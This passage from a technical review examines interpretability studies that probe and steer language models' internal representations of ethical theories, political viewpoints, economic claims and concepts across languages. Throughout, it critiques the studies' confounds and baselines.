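The figures for virtue are hard to interpret without knowing how often each answer is correct. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 virtue cases from ETHICS and found that the trait did not apply in about 88 per cent of them. If the same proportion held in the cases Xu and colleagues used, a probe that always answered no would score about 88 per cent. An accuracy of 95 per cent would then be a modest improvement, and the deontology probe's 67 per cent would be worse than always answering no.

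The probes also stayed highly confident where they failed. For some pairs of subsets, the typical gap between a probe's confidence and its accuracy was more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues concluded that the representations of different theories share features, and that these features trigger a probe in the wrong setting.

### Conflicting probes and unstable answers

If a model represents the theories differently, they might pull its answer in different directions. To test this, Xu and colleagues applied the deontology and utilitarian probes to the same scenario, this time 90 per cent of the way through the model, and calculated a conflict score:

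C = |p_d - p_u| × min(c_d, c_u).

Here p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities for the same answer. Each probe's confidence is c = 2|p - 0.5|, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 0 or 1. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, and the conflict score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. If the second probability is 0.45 instead, the score falls to 0.05, although the probes still lean in opposite directions.

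The researchers selected scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of conflict scores and had each model answer each one ten times, at a setting that makes its choices more random. They measured instability by how evenly the answers were divided between A and B. The correlation between conflict and instability was 0.362 in Mistral-7B, 0.290 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.317 in Llama-3.3-70B, so conflict accounted for 8 to 13 per cent of the variation in instability among these scenarios. Leaving out the middle half of the scores tends to inflate a correlation, and the Mistral and Llama results come from only 62 scenarios each.

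A high score could also come from one probe failing on an unfamiliar kind of text, rather than from moral conflict. For example, the utilitarian probe was trained on pairs of situations, but a scenario from the deontology subset may be a single situation with an excuse. These probes are often confident and wrong when they are transferred to a different kind of text.

### Paraphrase, steering and difficulty

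After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran three checks, which they reported among its limitations. In the first, they reworded test scenarios without changing the meaning and compared the probes' predictions for the two versions. The correlation was low, so the probes depend at least partly on the wording of ETHICS.

Xu and colleagues maintain that the uneven transfer is still a robust finding because it doesn't depend on any claim about causes. The finding is robust as a description of how these probes performed on these texts. But if rewording a scenario can change a probe's prediction, testing the probe on a subset with different wording can change it too, even if the model represents right and wrong the same way in both subsets.

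They also steered the models along the probe directions. This changed how often a model answered A rather than B but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate. The probes may have detected the letter the model was about to output, because the activations came from the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, and all the prompts offered the same two letters. The failure to improve accuracy isn't conclusive by itself, because Yao and colleagues showed that a probe can read a property well even when steering with its weights doesn't change that property. The shift between A and B is more informative, since steering along a direction that represented only ethical content should not favour either letter.

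The researchers acknowledged that they had not controlled for scenario difficulty. An ambiguous or convoluted scenario could make the probes disagree and the model's answers vary, without one causing the other. Their preliminary analysis suggested that this might be happening. A better test would compare scenarios of similar difficulty, judged for example by how well the model predicts the text and how slightly it prefers one answer over another. Until someone does this, the correlation between probe disagreement and unstable answers is weak evidence that ethical theories compete inside a model.

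### Uneven transfer with one moral dimension

Xu and colleagues argue that if a model had only one dimension from good to bad, every probe would find it and transfer would be uniform. Because transfer was uneven, they conclude that models don't reduce ethics to a single dimension. That conclusion would follow if the subsets differed only in ethical theory, but they also differ in their situations, templates and questions.

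An invented example shows how one moral dimension could produce the same results. Suppose the first of two coordinates is 1 for good and -1 for bad in every subset, and the second represents a feature of the wording. In the commonsense subset, this feature happens to correlate with the verdict, so good actions are at (1, 2) and bad ones at (-1, -2). In the justice subset, the template fixes the feature at 3, so just situations are at (1, 3) and unjust ones at (-1, 3).

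A probe trained on the commonsense points would naturally use the line between them, which gives it weights of (1, 2) and a boundary at zero. Its readings are 5 and -5 on its own subset, but 7 and 5 on the justice subset. It therefore classifies every justice case as good, with a probability above 0.99, and is correct half the time. A probe trained on the justice points uses only the first coordinate, because the second never varies there, and it classifies every commonsense case correctly. So high confidence on a subset the probe wasn't trained on doesn't require separate representations of the theories either.

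Subtracting each subset's mean before the test would fix the problem in this example by moving the justice points to (1, 0) and (-1, 0). Xu and colleagues scaled the activations using only the training data, so a constant difference between subsets would have remained. Repeating their transfer tests with each subset centred separately would show how much of the failure comes from such differences. Centring would not remove a wording cue that points to one verdict in one subset and the opposite verdict in another.

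Another problem is that the correct answers don't always indicate what is good. In the virtue subset, "yes" means that a trait fits the behaviour, even if the trait is a vice. If someone keeps a lost wallet, the action is bad but the correct answer for "dishonest" is yes. In the utilitarian subset, the correct answer is the position of the more pleasant situation, and Xu and colleagues assigned that position at random. A model with a perfect good-bad dimension could therefore use it for justice and commonsense morality and still show little transfer to virtue or utilitarianism.

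The results rule out the simplest case, in which all five probes find the same direction and the same boundary. They leave open whether the differences come from the theories or the datasets. Other work offers some evidence of a shared dimension. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) describes another paper, by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, on eleven models and six moral systems. In that work, directions built from contrasts between theories could substitute for one another in steering. Their effects passed through a shared low-dimensional subspace, which the three researchers relate to endorsement, roughly whether the model approves of something.

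### Probing for theories during reasoning

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge 1,200 scenarios from ETHICS and two other benchmarks, using the same four-step instructions for every case. The model had to identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at the situation from several perspectives and reach a judgement. The researchers avoided words such as "duties" and "consequences" in the instructions.

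Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five theories according to how much each step relied on them. The theories were deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism (based on principles nobody could reasonably reject) and contractarianism (based on rules that self-interested people would agree on). Huang and colleagues then trained probes on Llama and Qwen to predict this division from the activation at the end of each step. Xu and colleagues' probes, by contrast, were meant to detect the correct answer rather than the theory behind the reasoning.

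Huang and colleagues scored the probes with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted division matches the actual one and rises as they differ. At the best layer, it was 0.123 for Llama and 0.137 for Qwen, compared with 0.159 and 0.165 for a baseline that always predicted the average division for the step. The activations therefore contain some information about the theories. Probes on 26 of Llama's 81 layers did almost as well as the best one, so the information isn't confined to a single layer. A probe trained on one model and applied to the other did worse than the baseline, so the two models don't seem to share a direction for each theory.

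The uniform instructions prevent a probe from succeeding just by recognizing a question format, but the scenarios still vary with the theory. On deontology cases from ETHICS, deontology was the most common leading theory in the last step for all three models, and virtue ethics was the most common on virtue cases. So a probe could beat the baseline by recognizing the type of case. A fairer baseline would predict the average division for each step within each subset.

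Another difficulty is that the labels depend on text the model has just written. If a step mentions duties and rights, the scoring model will probably give points to deontology, and the activation at the end of the step may carry information about those words. A baseline trained only on word counts would show how much the activations add to what the words alone predict.

The labels are also rather imprecise. The leading theory in a step received a median of 35 points out of 100. Human annotators' divisions of the points had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the scoring model's. That is only slightly higher than the similarity of 0.82 between an even split of 20 points per theory and a split of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0.

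In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues told six OpenAI models to judge the same 100 scenarios under each of the five theories, and the instructed theory was the leading one in about 96 per cent of responses. This design removes the link between theory and scenario, but the activations of these models aren't public. A smaller test with 90 scenarios included Llama and Qwen, but the researchers again scored only the text.

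### The same case under several theories

Other researchers have also varied the theory while keeping the case constant, but most have examined only the models' answers. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) covers 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which one can typically save several people by sacrificing another, each under ten ethical perspectives. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum asked three models about closely related versions of the same scenario under deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They translated the answers into formal logic and found contradictions in answers given under the same theory, at rates of up to 78 per cent. Telling a model to reason as a utilitarian therefore doesn't guarantee consistent utilitarian reasoning, which makes an average of its activations under that instruction harder to interpret.

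Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, did compare activations for the same cases, but their method starts from ETHICS. They looked for attention heads, the separate parts of each attention step, whose output predicted the answers in both its deontology and utilitarianism subsets. The deontology questions are about whether an action is acceptable, and the utilitarianism questions are about which of two situations is more pleasant, so a head that predicts the answers to both may help with answering questions in general. They then reduced the influence of these shared heads on the parts of the network they had associated with one theory or the other. They recorded activations for the same 14,167 everyday dilemmas from Reddit while suppressing each theory in turn.

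Yuan and colleagues used these activations to derive directions for steering the model between the theories. One of their main measures was whether the model continued the words "From a" with "utilitarian" or "deontological". This is better evidence that they could control which theory the model named than that they changed how it reasoned.

Xu and Sun come closest to running the experiment needed to address the confound. They gave 64 dilemmas to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They presented each dilemma once with a neutral request for a decision and reasons, and again with an instruction to apply either Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism, including a definition of the theory. At layer 20 of 32, they subtracted the neutral activation from the instructed one and averaged the differences to get a vector v_K for the Kantian instruction and v_U for the utilitarian one. Both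 vectors came from the same dilemmas, so the dilemmas' subject matter could not explain a difference between them.

One can split the two vectors into a shared part s and a specific part d:

s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K - v_U)/2.

Then v_K = s + d and v_U = s - d, where s is the shared part and d is the specific part. If v_K and v_U have equal length and cosine c, the specific part accounts for (1 - c)/2 of their squared length. In these models that fraction was 5 to 8 per cent, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part was also present for virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism. It resembled the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical theory more than it resembled the effect of a filler paragraph.

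Most of the difference between "Kantian" and "neutral" activations in this experiment thus comes from the request to apply a theory at all. This effect isn't specific to ethics, since instructions to take an economic or legal perspective also had a shared component, whose cosine with the ethical one was about 0.7. Comparing "answer as a Keynesian" with a neutral instruction would probably give much the same result, so it would be better to compare the Keynesian instruction directly with an Austrian one.

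Steering confirmed that the Kantian and utilitarian vectors are nearly interchangeable. Xu and Sun had another model score how well each answer applied each theory, on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching between the Kantian and utilitarian instructions changed these scores by 0.74 to 0.98 on average. Switching between the two vectors changed them by no more than a few hundredths, and sometimes the answers were identical word for word. The same method moved answers towards the requested tone when it used vectors for optimism and pessimism, so it can work when the alternatives have less in common.

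Steering with only the theory-specific part, at higher strengths, still had 25% to 40% of the effect of an instruction without degrading the text. This is evidence against the idea that the models treat the two theories as the same.

Replacing the activation at the last prompt token in every layer achieved at most a tenth. The model apparently continues to use the instruction's tokens while it writes, so reading only the last token of a prompt, as Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan did, could miss much of what distinguishes the theories.

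These results also call for caution because when Xu and Sun had a second model score some of the answers, its scores for how Kantian they were agreed only weakly with the first model's. The definitions in the instructions also use different words, so part of d may represent vocabulary.

Xu and Sun measured how a theory shifts the activations for a case, but not whether the theories share a representation of the verdict. One could test this by training a probe for approval under the Kantian instruction and applying it to the same dilemmas under the utilitarian one. The questions and answer format would also be identical, so differences between datasets could not explain a failure to transfer. The most useful cases would be those where the theories disagree, such as a lie that saves a life. The probe's reading for such a case should change with the theory if it tracks the verdict, and stay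 the same if it responds only to the case itself.

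## Probes for political and economic viewpoint

Members of the US Congress vote on hundreds of bills, and political scientists use these votes to score each member on a scale from liberal to conservative. Researchers can train a probe to predict these scores, which come from people's behaviour outside the model. Ethical theories have no comparable measure, so the researchers who studied them had to rely on benchmark questions or on another model's judgement of a text.

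Unlike most of the ethics probes, political probes target the viewpoint term b_v in the equation h(c,v) = m + a_c + b_v + i_cv. If a model represents viewpoint separately from concept, a probe trained to tell conservative from liberal texts about taxation should also work on texts about abortion or immigration.

### Predicting how politicians vote

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied three chat models with 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. They wrote one prompt for each member of the 116th US Congress (2019 to 2021) and one for the President, 552 in total. Each prompt asked for a statement by the politician and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". Only the name varied, and no prompt mentioned a topic.

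The researchers recorded the output of every attention head at the end of each prompt. These models have 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there were 1,024 heads per model, and each head's output is a list of 128 numbers. For each head, they looked for weights θ whose weighted sum θ · x would predict a politician's score y from the head's output x. The scores came from DW-NOMINATE, a standard method for turning voting records into positions from -1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The best weights are those that minimize

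Σ(y - θ · x)² + λ|θ|².

The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors over all politicians in the training set. The second term, with λ set to 1, penalizes large weights because they would let the probe fit peculiarities of a few hundred names.

Kim and colleagues trained each probe on half the politicians, tested it on the other half and then swapped the halves. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the actual order and 0 if the two are unrelated. The best single head reached 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. When they shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best heads reached only about 0.15, so the method cannot fit just any set of labels. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones.

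Much of this correlation could come from party membership. Suppose the two parties are the same size and every Democrat is to the left of every Republican. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75 with the true scores. To reach 0.87, it would need a correlation of about 0.5 within each party. The probes therefore seem to detect some differences between moderate and radical members of the same party, but much less reliably than the overall figures suggest.

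### From names to political content

Because the prompts contained little apart from a name, the models might have memorized the politicians' scores, which are public. To check this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without further training, to prompts about 400 US news outlets. They compared the predictions with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced panels rate news articles from left to right. The rank correlation was 0.798 in Llama 2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. So the direction isn't specific to politicians or their voting scores. It could still depend on each name's reputation, since these prompts had no political content either.

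In Llama 2, the probes did less well on 411 political parties from around the world, with a correlation of 0.531. The correlation was above 0.9 in New Zealand and Australia and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but in some other countries it was weak or even negative. The model may know less about the parties in those countries, or left and right may divide politics differently there.

The researchers also had the models write essays on policy issues and applied the probes at every token. In an essay that set out both sides of the immigration debate, the probe on one of Mistral's heads gave a liberal reading on the arguments for immigration and a conservative reading on the arguments against it. The probe followed the view being described at each point, although the essay took neither side. A probe for economic schools that worked like this would detect that a passage explains Keynes's theory,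 but not whether the writer accepts it. Kim and colleagues gave only examples of these readings and left a systematic evaluation for later work.

The zero point of the scale may not transfer to essays. The average probe reading over 90 essays per model was slightly conservative for all three models. But when the same models wrote short statements on the same nine issues, GPT-4o rated those statements as liberal on average. The essays and statements came from different prompts, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a reason to trust a probe's ordering of texts more than its classification of a particular text as conservative.

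### Steering on subjects the probe never saw

Kim and colleagues steered the models by adding ασθ to each selected head's output, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations and α sets the strength and sign. They asked the models for statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and climate change, and varied α from -30 to 30. GPT-4o rated all 1,134 statements for political slant. Ten people with mixed political views rated a sample of 21, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

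A higher α made the statements more conservative. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. The correlation was positive for all nine issues, strongest for immigration and abortion and weaker for free speech and trust in science. When α was above 30 or below −30, fewer than 40 per cent of the texts were coherent.

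The training prompts had named no topic, so these directions had not been trained on any of the nine issues. This is good evidence that many subjects share a viewpoint component. The researchers also tested two events from after Llama 2's training data ends, a law on nuclear energy and a strike by car workers, which they described neutrally in the prompt. Steering still worked, with correlations of 0.479 and 0.470, although there were only 21 texts per event. The model supported the nuclear law in both directions, emphasizing environmental benefits when steered left and restrictions on fuel from Russia and China when steered right. A shared concept whose relations change with the viewpoint might produce this output, but the experiment didn't examine how the model represents nuclear energy.

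Steering also showed that a probe can detect information that the model makes little use of. In Llama 2, a probe on one head in layer 26 predicted the politicians' scores with a correlation of 0.84. But when the researchers steered only the heads from layer 22 onwards, α had no measurable effect on the text's slant. Steering the heads in the first 21 layers had a clear effect, with a correlation of 0.540.

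### One political line or four

In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided politics into four dimensions, based on an online quiz called 8values, because a single left-right scale is crude. They give the example of France's National Front, a party known as far right that supported left-leaning economic policies.

| Dimension | Left | Right | Some of the topics |
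|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, banking, jobs |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, technology |

Hu and colleagues collected 970 news headlines on 17 topics and had GPT-4o comment on each from the left and the right, using keywords such as "wealth redistribution" or "deregulation". They derived directions for each dimension in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. At the best layers, linear probes distinguished left from right with an average accuracy of 92 to 96 per cent, depending on the model.

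The four directions became more distinct with depth. In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, one method produced directions for economic equality and civil authority with a cosine similarity of 0.85, even though economic equality is a left-wing position and civil authority a right-wing one. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to -0.17. Directions from different dimensions were generally only weakly related in the late layers.

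Hu and colleagues wanted to separate the dimensions, so this was a success for them. It is also evidence against a single viewpoint part that applies to every subject. If the shift from left to right on taxes has little to do with the shift on abortion, much of the difference between the sides belongs to the interaction i_cv. However, the labels could partly explain the result. The civil dimension defines the left as the side of liberty, but in American debates about guns, the appeal to liberty usually comes from conservatives. Some of the comments labeled "left" in that dimension may therefore resemble conservative ones.

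Hu and colleagues tested their probes on statements based on the 8values quiz and on a media-bias page of the news site AllSides. The four separate probes remained accurate, while a single left-right probe became less accurate. The statements were new but covered the same subjects as the training data, which took its keywords from the same quiz and its headlines from AllSides. With 17 topics, the researchers could have run a stricter test by training on jobs and banking and testing on taxes, or by applying the economic probe to abortion. They don't describe a test of either kind.

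Hu and colleagues were able to steer models on particular economic questions. When they asked Mistral 7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth, the version steered towards equality replied that inherited wealth doesn't necessarily reflect a person's effort or value to society. The version steered towards the market praised inheritance as a way to pass on assets and provide security. Steering was less successful on some other topics, such as healthcare. They suspect this is because their mostly American headlines associated healthcare with private provision.

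### English directions in other languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested whether a political direction from English texts works in other languages. They gave seven models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions about subjects from the economy to religion and sex, in 14 languages. They steered only Llama 3.1 8B, and only in English, French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish.

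The researchers trained probes on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts and selected the 256 attention heads that best distinguished the two. For each head, they subtracted the average output for one side from the average for the other and used the resulting vector to steer the model. In English, steering moved the answers towards the intended side with all 11 wordings of the instructions. The same vectors also shifted the answers in the other four languages.

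In some of these languages, however, the model often stopped giving usable answers. When Gurgurov and colleagues steered it towards the liberal side at a strength of 25, it gave no usable answer to an average of about 33 of the 62 propositions in Turkish, compared with 1.4 in English. Before steering, the Turkish average was below one. The Turkish result at that strength is therefore based on about half of the propositions.

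The questionnaire covers many subjects, but its scoring combines the answers into two coordinates, one economic and one social. A shift in either coordinate could come from changed answers to many propositions or from complete reversals on a few. Gurgurov and colleagues also didn't exclude any of the questionnaire's subjects from the training texts. Their evidence is therefore stronger for transfer between languages than for transfer between topics.

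### A partisan direction from tweets

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used a much larger collection of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Tam trained probes on the activation at the last token of each tweet in Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether the author was a Republican or a Democrat. At layer 18, the probe scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94 per cent of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. These are different measures, and the probe was also trained on many thousands of labelled tweets, so the gap may not come entirely from information that the model encodes but doesn't use in its answers.

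The probe worked poorly in the first few layers and improved up to about layer 14. Tam interprets this to mean that the early layers represent little more than vocabulary and that later layers form an abstract political representation. But information from earlier words reaches the last token's activation only gradually across layers, so a probe that only detected partisan vocabulary would also improve with depth. A word-count baseline would help separate the two explanations.

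Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one produced a much worse direction, with a 71.5 per cent chance of ordering two tweets correctly. Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, as Tam concludes, but the gap between the two probes' results doesn't prove it, because the successful probe also uses a single direction. The difference between averages can work badly when tweets also vary along that direction for other reasons, such as their subject.

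Subject matter is a serious problem here because the parties tweet about different things. Tam decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders and examined the ten features with the most weight in predicting party. One was active on tweets attacking the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another was active on tweets about voting rights and democracy, and its top 30 were all Democratic. A probe could predict party well by adding up such features, without representing how the parties differ on the same subject. Tam reports cross-validation, but no test on tweets about a subject absent from the probe's training data.

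She steered the model on 150 prompts about contested issues. When steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for a more equitable system, and when steered right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians. The output didn't always match the parties' positions. Enlarging the Supreme Court is a Democratic proposal, but steering left produced a made-up warning against it from Barack Obama. Removing the direction didn't reliably make the text neutral.

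Steering also changed the answers to some questions that weren't explicitly political. When asked about the American Dream, the model mentioned the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates and the treatment of Black Americans when steered to the left, and a conservative radio programme and a book on liberty when steered to the right. According to Tam, recommendations for cars and home energy didn't change. These examples suggest that the direction represents more than a list of campaign topics. The evidence would be stronger if she had reported how often the changes went the expected way and had also steered with random directions of the same size, since any large change to the activations can alter a text.

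### What each side means by taxation

Even a political direction that worked on every topic wouldn't show that liberals and conservatives share a concept of taxation inside the model. An invented example with three coordinates makes this clear:

- taxation in conservative texts: (1, 2, 0)
- public spending in conservative texts: (1, 0, 0)
- taxation in liberal texts: (-1, 0, 2)
- public spending in liberal texts: (-1, 0, 0)

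The first coordinate shows whether a text is conservative or liberal. A probe trained to read it from texts about public spending will also classify every text about taxation correctly, so it passes the test on new topics. But taxation texts differ from spending texts by (0, 2, 0) on the conservative side and by (0, 0, 2) on the liberal side, and the cosine between these vectors is 0. A taxation probe trained on the conservative texts would classify both liberal texts as spending.

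Steering would seem to work in this example too. Adding (2, 0, 0) to liberal taxation moves it to (1, 0, 2), which has the conservative value on the first coordinate, so any later step that depends only on that coordinate would now produce conservative language. But the new point is still about 2.8 away from the point for taxation in conservative texts, compared with 3.5 before steering.

*Persona Perspectives* (2026) compares the relations among words under liberal and conservative personas, but none of the studies of political directions described here tests whether a concept probe transfers from one side to the other.

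### Economic claims on which the sides disagree

In economics, the available evidence comes mostly from models' answers. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) starts from a benchmark of 10,490 causal claims from leading economics and finance journals. Each claim has a cause, an outcome and the direction of the effect that the original study found. Given a description of the context, a model has to classify the effect as positive, negative, absent or mixed.

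Lee and colleagues looked for claims on which two views of economic policy predict different results. For instance, on a market-oriented view, a higher minimum wage reduces hiring because labour costs more, while on an intervention-oriented view, employment may not fall, because workers have more to spend or because employers and workers find better matches. The researchers asked four language models what each view would predict for each claim, without telling them the study's result. They then took a majority vote of the models' answers for each view and called a claim contested if the two votes differed.

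This produced 1,056 contested claims, about 10 per cent of the benchmark. Two economics professors reviewed the classifications of a sample of 126 claims and accepted 94 and 98 per cent of them respectively. Their approval supports the labels, but they were reviewing the models' proposed labels, and it is easier to agree with a proposed label than to reach the same one independently. The labels are language models' predictions of what the two camps would say, rather than records of what named economists have said.

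Lee and colleagues then tested 20 models. In 878 of the contested claims, the published result matched one of the two predictions. It matched the intervention-oriented prediction in 507 cases ("intervention-truth") and the market-oriented one in 371 ("market-truth").

| Average accuracy | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested claims | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| Contested claims | 60.8% | 51.7% |
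| Intervention-truth claims | 72.5% | 66.1% |
| Market-truth claims | 64.1% | 51.9% |

Contested claims were harder for every model. The gap between intervention-truth and market-truth claims averaged 8.5 percentage points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones, and 17 of the 20 models did better on intervention-truth claims. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did slightly better on market-truth claims. By subject, the gap was 20.2 points in healthcare, 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, and 1.0 in trade, which had few claims.

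Little of the gap seems to come from market-truth claims being harder. The researchers had GPT-5-mini rate each claim's difficulty from 1 to 5, then paired market-truth and intervention-truth claims of the same subject and difficulty. With 352 claims on each side, the average gap was 9.5 points, compared with 10.5 before matching, and the same 17 models favoured intervention-truth claims. However, a language model's ratings may miss some of what makes a claim hard for other models.

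Another explanation is that the models have learned what economists usually find. The published result favoured the intervention-oriented prediction in 57.7 per cent of the 878 claims. When the models gave one of the two predicted answers, they chose the intervention-oriented one at nearly the same rate, 59.5 per cent. A model that answered at random at this rate, whatever the claim, would get 59.5 per cent of intervention-truth claims and 40.5 per cent of market-truth claims right, a gap of 19 points without any preference for intervention. Matching by difficulty doesn't rule this out, because the model would answer the matched claims in the same way. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of published results may contribute to the pattern.

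Two Qwen models showed the gap even before instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The gap grew from 11.5 points before this training to 16.4 after it in the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 9.9 to 20.3 in the 8-billion-parameter one. So at least part of the asymmetry in these models comes from learning to predict text.

### One representation with a tilt, or two representations

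Two quite different models could give the answers Lee and colleagues recorded. One has a single representation of the minimum wage and a single estimate of its effect on employment, with a constant bias towards the intervention-oriented answer. The other has two representations, one tied to labour costs and one tied to workers' spending, and uses the second more often. Both would do worse on contested claims than on uncontested ones, and could judge 70 per cent of intervention-truth claims and 60 per cent of market-truth claims correctly.

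The variation between subjects doesn't settle the question, because a constant tilt could produce it. A tilt changes an answer only when the model's estimate is close to the boundary between two answers, so the same tilt produces a larger gap in healthcare than in trade if more healthcare claims are close to that boundary. Putting examples in the prompt doesn't settle the question either. When Lee and colleagues showed the models one solved claim that favoured either intervention or the market before asking about another, the effects were small and differed between models.

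Researchers could use activations to test whether the model has one representation or two. Besides running a transfer test between market-oriented and intervention-oriented arguments, they could intervene in the model. If it has one representation, removing one direction should reduce the tilt across subjects. If it has two, changing which one the model uses should change its reasons as well as its answer. Lee and colleagues supplement their tests with the logit lens, which converts intermediate-layer activations into next-token probabilities. This can show at which layer the model begins to favour an answer, but not whether different arguments involve the same representation of the minimum wage.

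A useful next step would be to derive a political direction with the method of Kim and colleagues and remove it while an open model answers the contested claims. If the gap shrank and the model stayed as accurate on uncontested claims, a general political leaning would be part of the cause. If the gap stayed the same, the cause would more likely be specific to economics.

### Schools of economics

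Nobody seems to have published a probe or a feature study of Austrian, Keynesian, Marxian or monetarist thought. (Monetarists explain inflation mainly by growth in the quantity of money.) The nearest substitutes are the data of Hu and colleagues, which contrast equality with the market, and the study by Lee and colleagues, which contrasts intervention with the market.

Neither contrast matches the disagreement about interest. Austrians and monetarists tend to support free markets, but they have different theories of money and capital. Keynes and Marx both criticized the market economy of their time, so a probe that placed texts on a scale from pro-intervention to pro-market could put theirs close together, even though they explain the £5 differently. An experiment on the schools would need passages labelled by the explanation they give, including some from authors who share an explanation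 but disagree about policy.

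## Whether a concept keeps its representation across languages, formats and framings

Researchers have swapped one language for another inside a model while leaving the concept in place, but nobody seems to have swapped Keynes for Böhm-Bawerk in the same way while keeping the concept of interest. The extra £5 is "interest" in English, "intérêt" in French and "Zins" in German. A model that has learned all three languages could represent one concept and, separately, the language, or it could represent three concepts that it has learned to translate into one another.

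### Swapping the word or the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether a concept keeps its representation across languages. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a source prompt and a target prompt, copies an activation from the source run into the target run at a chosen token and layer, and lets the target run continue. If the output changes, the later layers use something in the copied activation. Unlike steering, patching doesn't require the researcher to find a direction first.

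Dumas and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 200 pairs of translation prompts, each with five translated words as examples and a sixth word to translate. For each pair, they copied the activation at the last token of the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. Suppose the source prompt is to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt is to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Copying at layers 0 to 11 made little difference, and the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16, it tended to answer "limone", the Italian word for "lemon", so the copy had changed the output language but not the concept. At later layers, the copy changed both, and the answer became "libro", the Italian word for "book".

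To change the concept but not the language, the researchers copied activations at the word to be translated, rather than at the end of the prompt, from a given layer onwards. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book" if the copying began by about layer 15. Starting at a later layer didn't work because the information needed for the translation had already passed from the word to the end of the prompt.

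These swaps are compatible with two explanations. Either the model represents "book" independently of language, or it represents a German "book" and has a separate way of translating from German into each other language. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" over five source prompts, in which the word was in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. If each activation is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_l, the average over k languages is

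(1/k) Σ (z_C + z_l) = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_l,

which contains the whole concept part. If concept and language are inseparable, the average is a blend of five different things, and translation should suffer. In fact, the probability of the correct Chinese word increased. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not have this effect. Several other models, from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 2 70B, also translated the averaged concepts successfully.

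The improvement may have come partly from including the Chinese word among the five averaged words, since it was also the correct answer. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by inserting averages of non-English words into a prompt that asked for an English definition. The model's definitions were about as close to those in a multilingual dictionary as the ones it wrote when given the English word, or slightly closer.

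The averaging test is good evidence that languages share part of a concept's representation, but it doesn't establish additive separation. In the earlier crossed example, which isn't additive, averaging over the two schools puts interest at (3, 0) and profit at (1, 0), so later layers could still distinguish them. The experiments also used simple words. Dumas and colleagues did not test words that are hard to translate, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

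### Sentences, sums and code

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found similar patterns in ordinary sentences. They compared the last-token activations for 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. They also applied the logit lens to Llama 3 as it read 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia. From about layer 17 until layer 31, the activations were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. In Baichuan 2, whose training data is mostly Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English.

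Interventions in these layers also worked across languages. Steering Llama 3 with the difference between its activations for the English words "Good" and "Bad" made its continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts more positive or negative, usually with little loss of fluency. This worked about as well as using the same pair of words in the language of the text.

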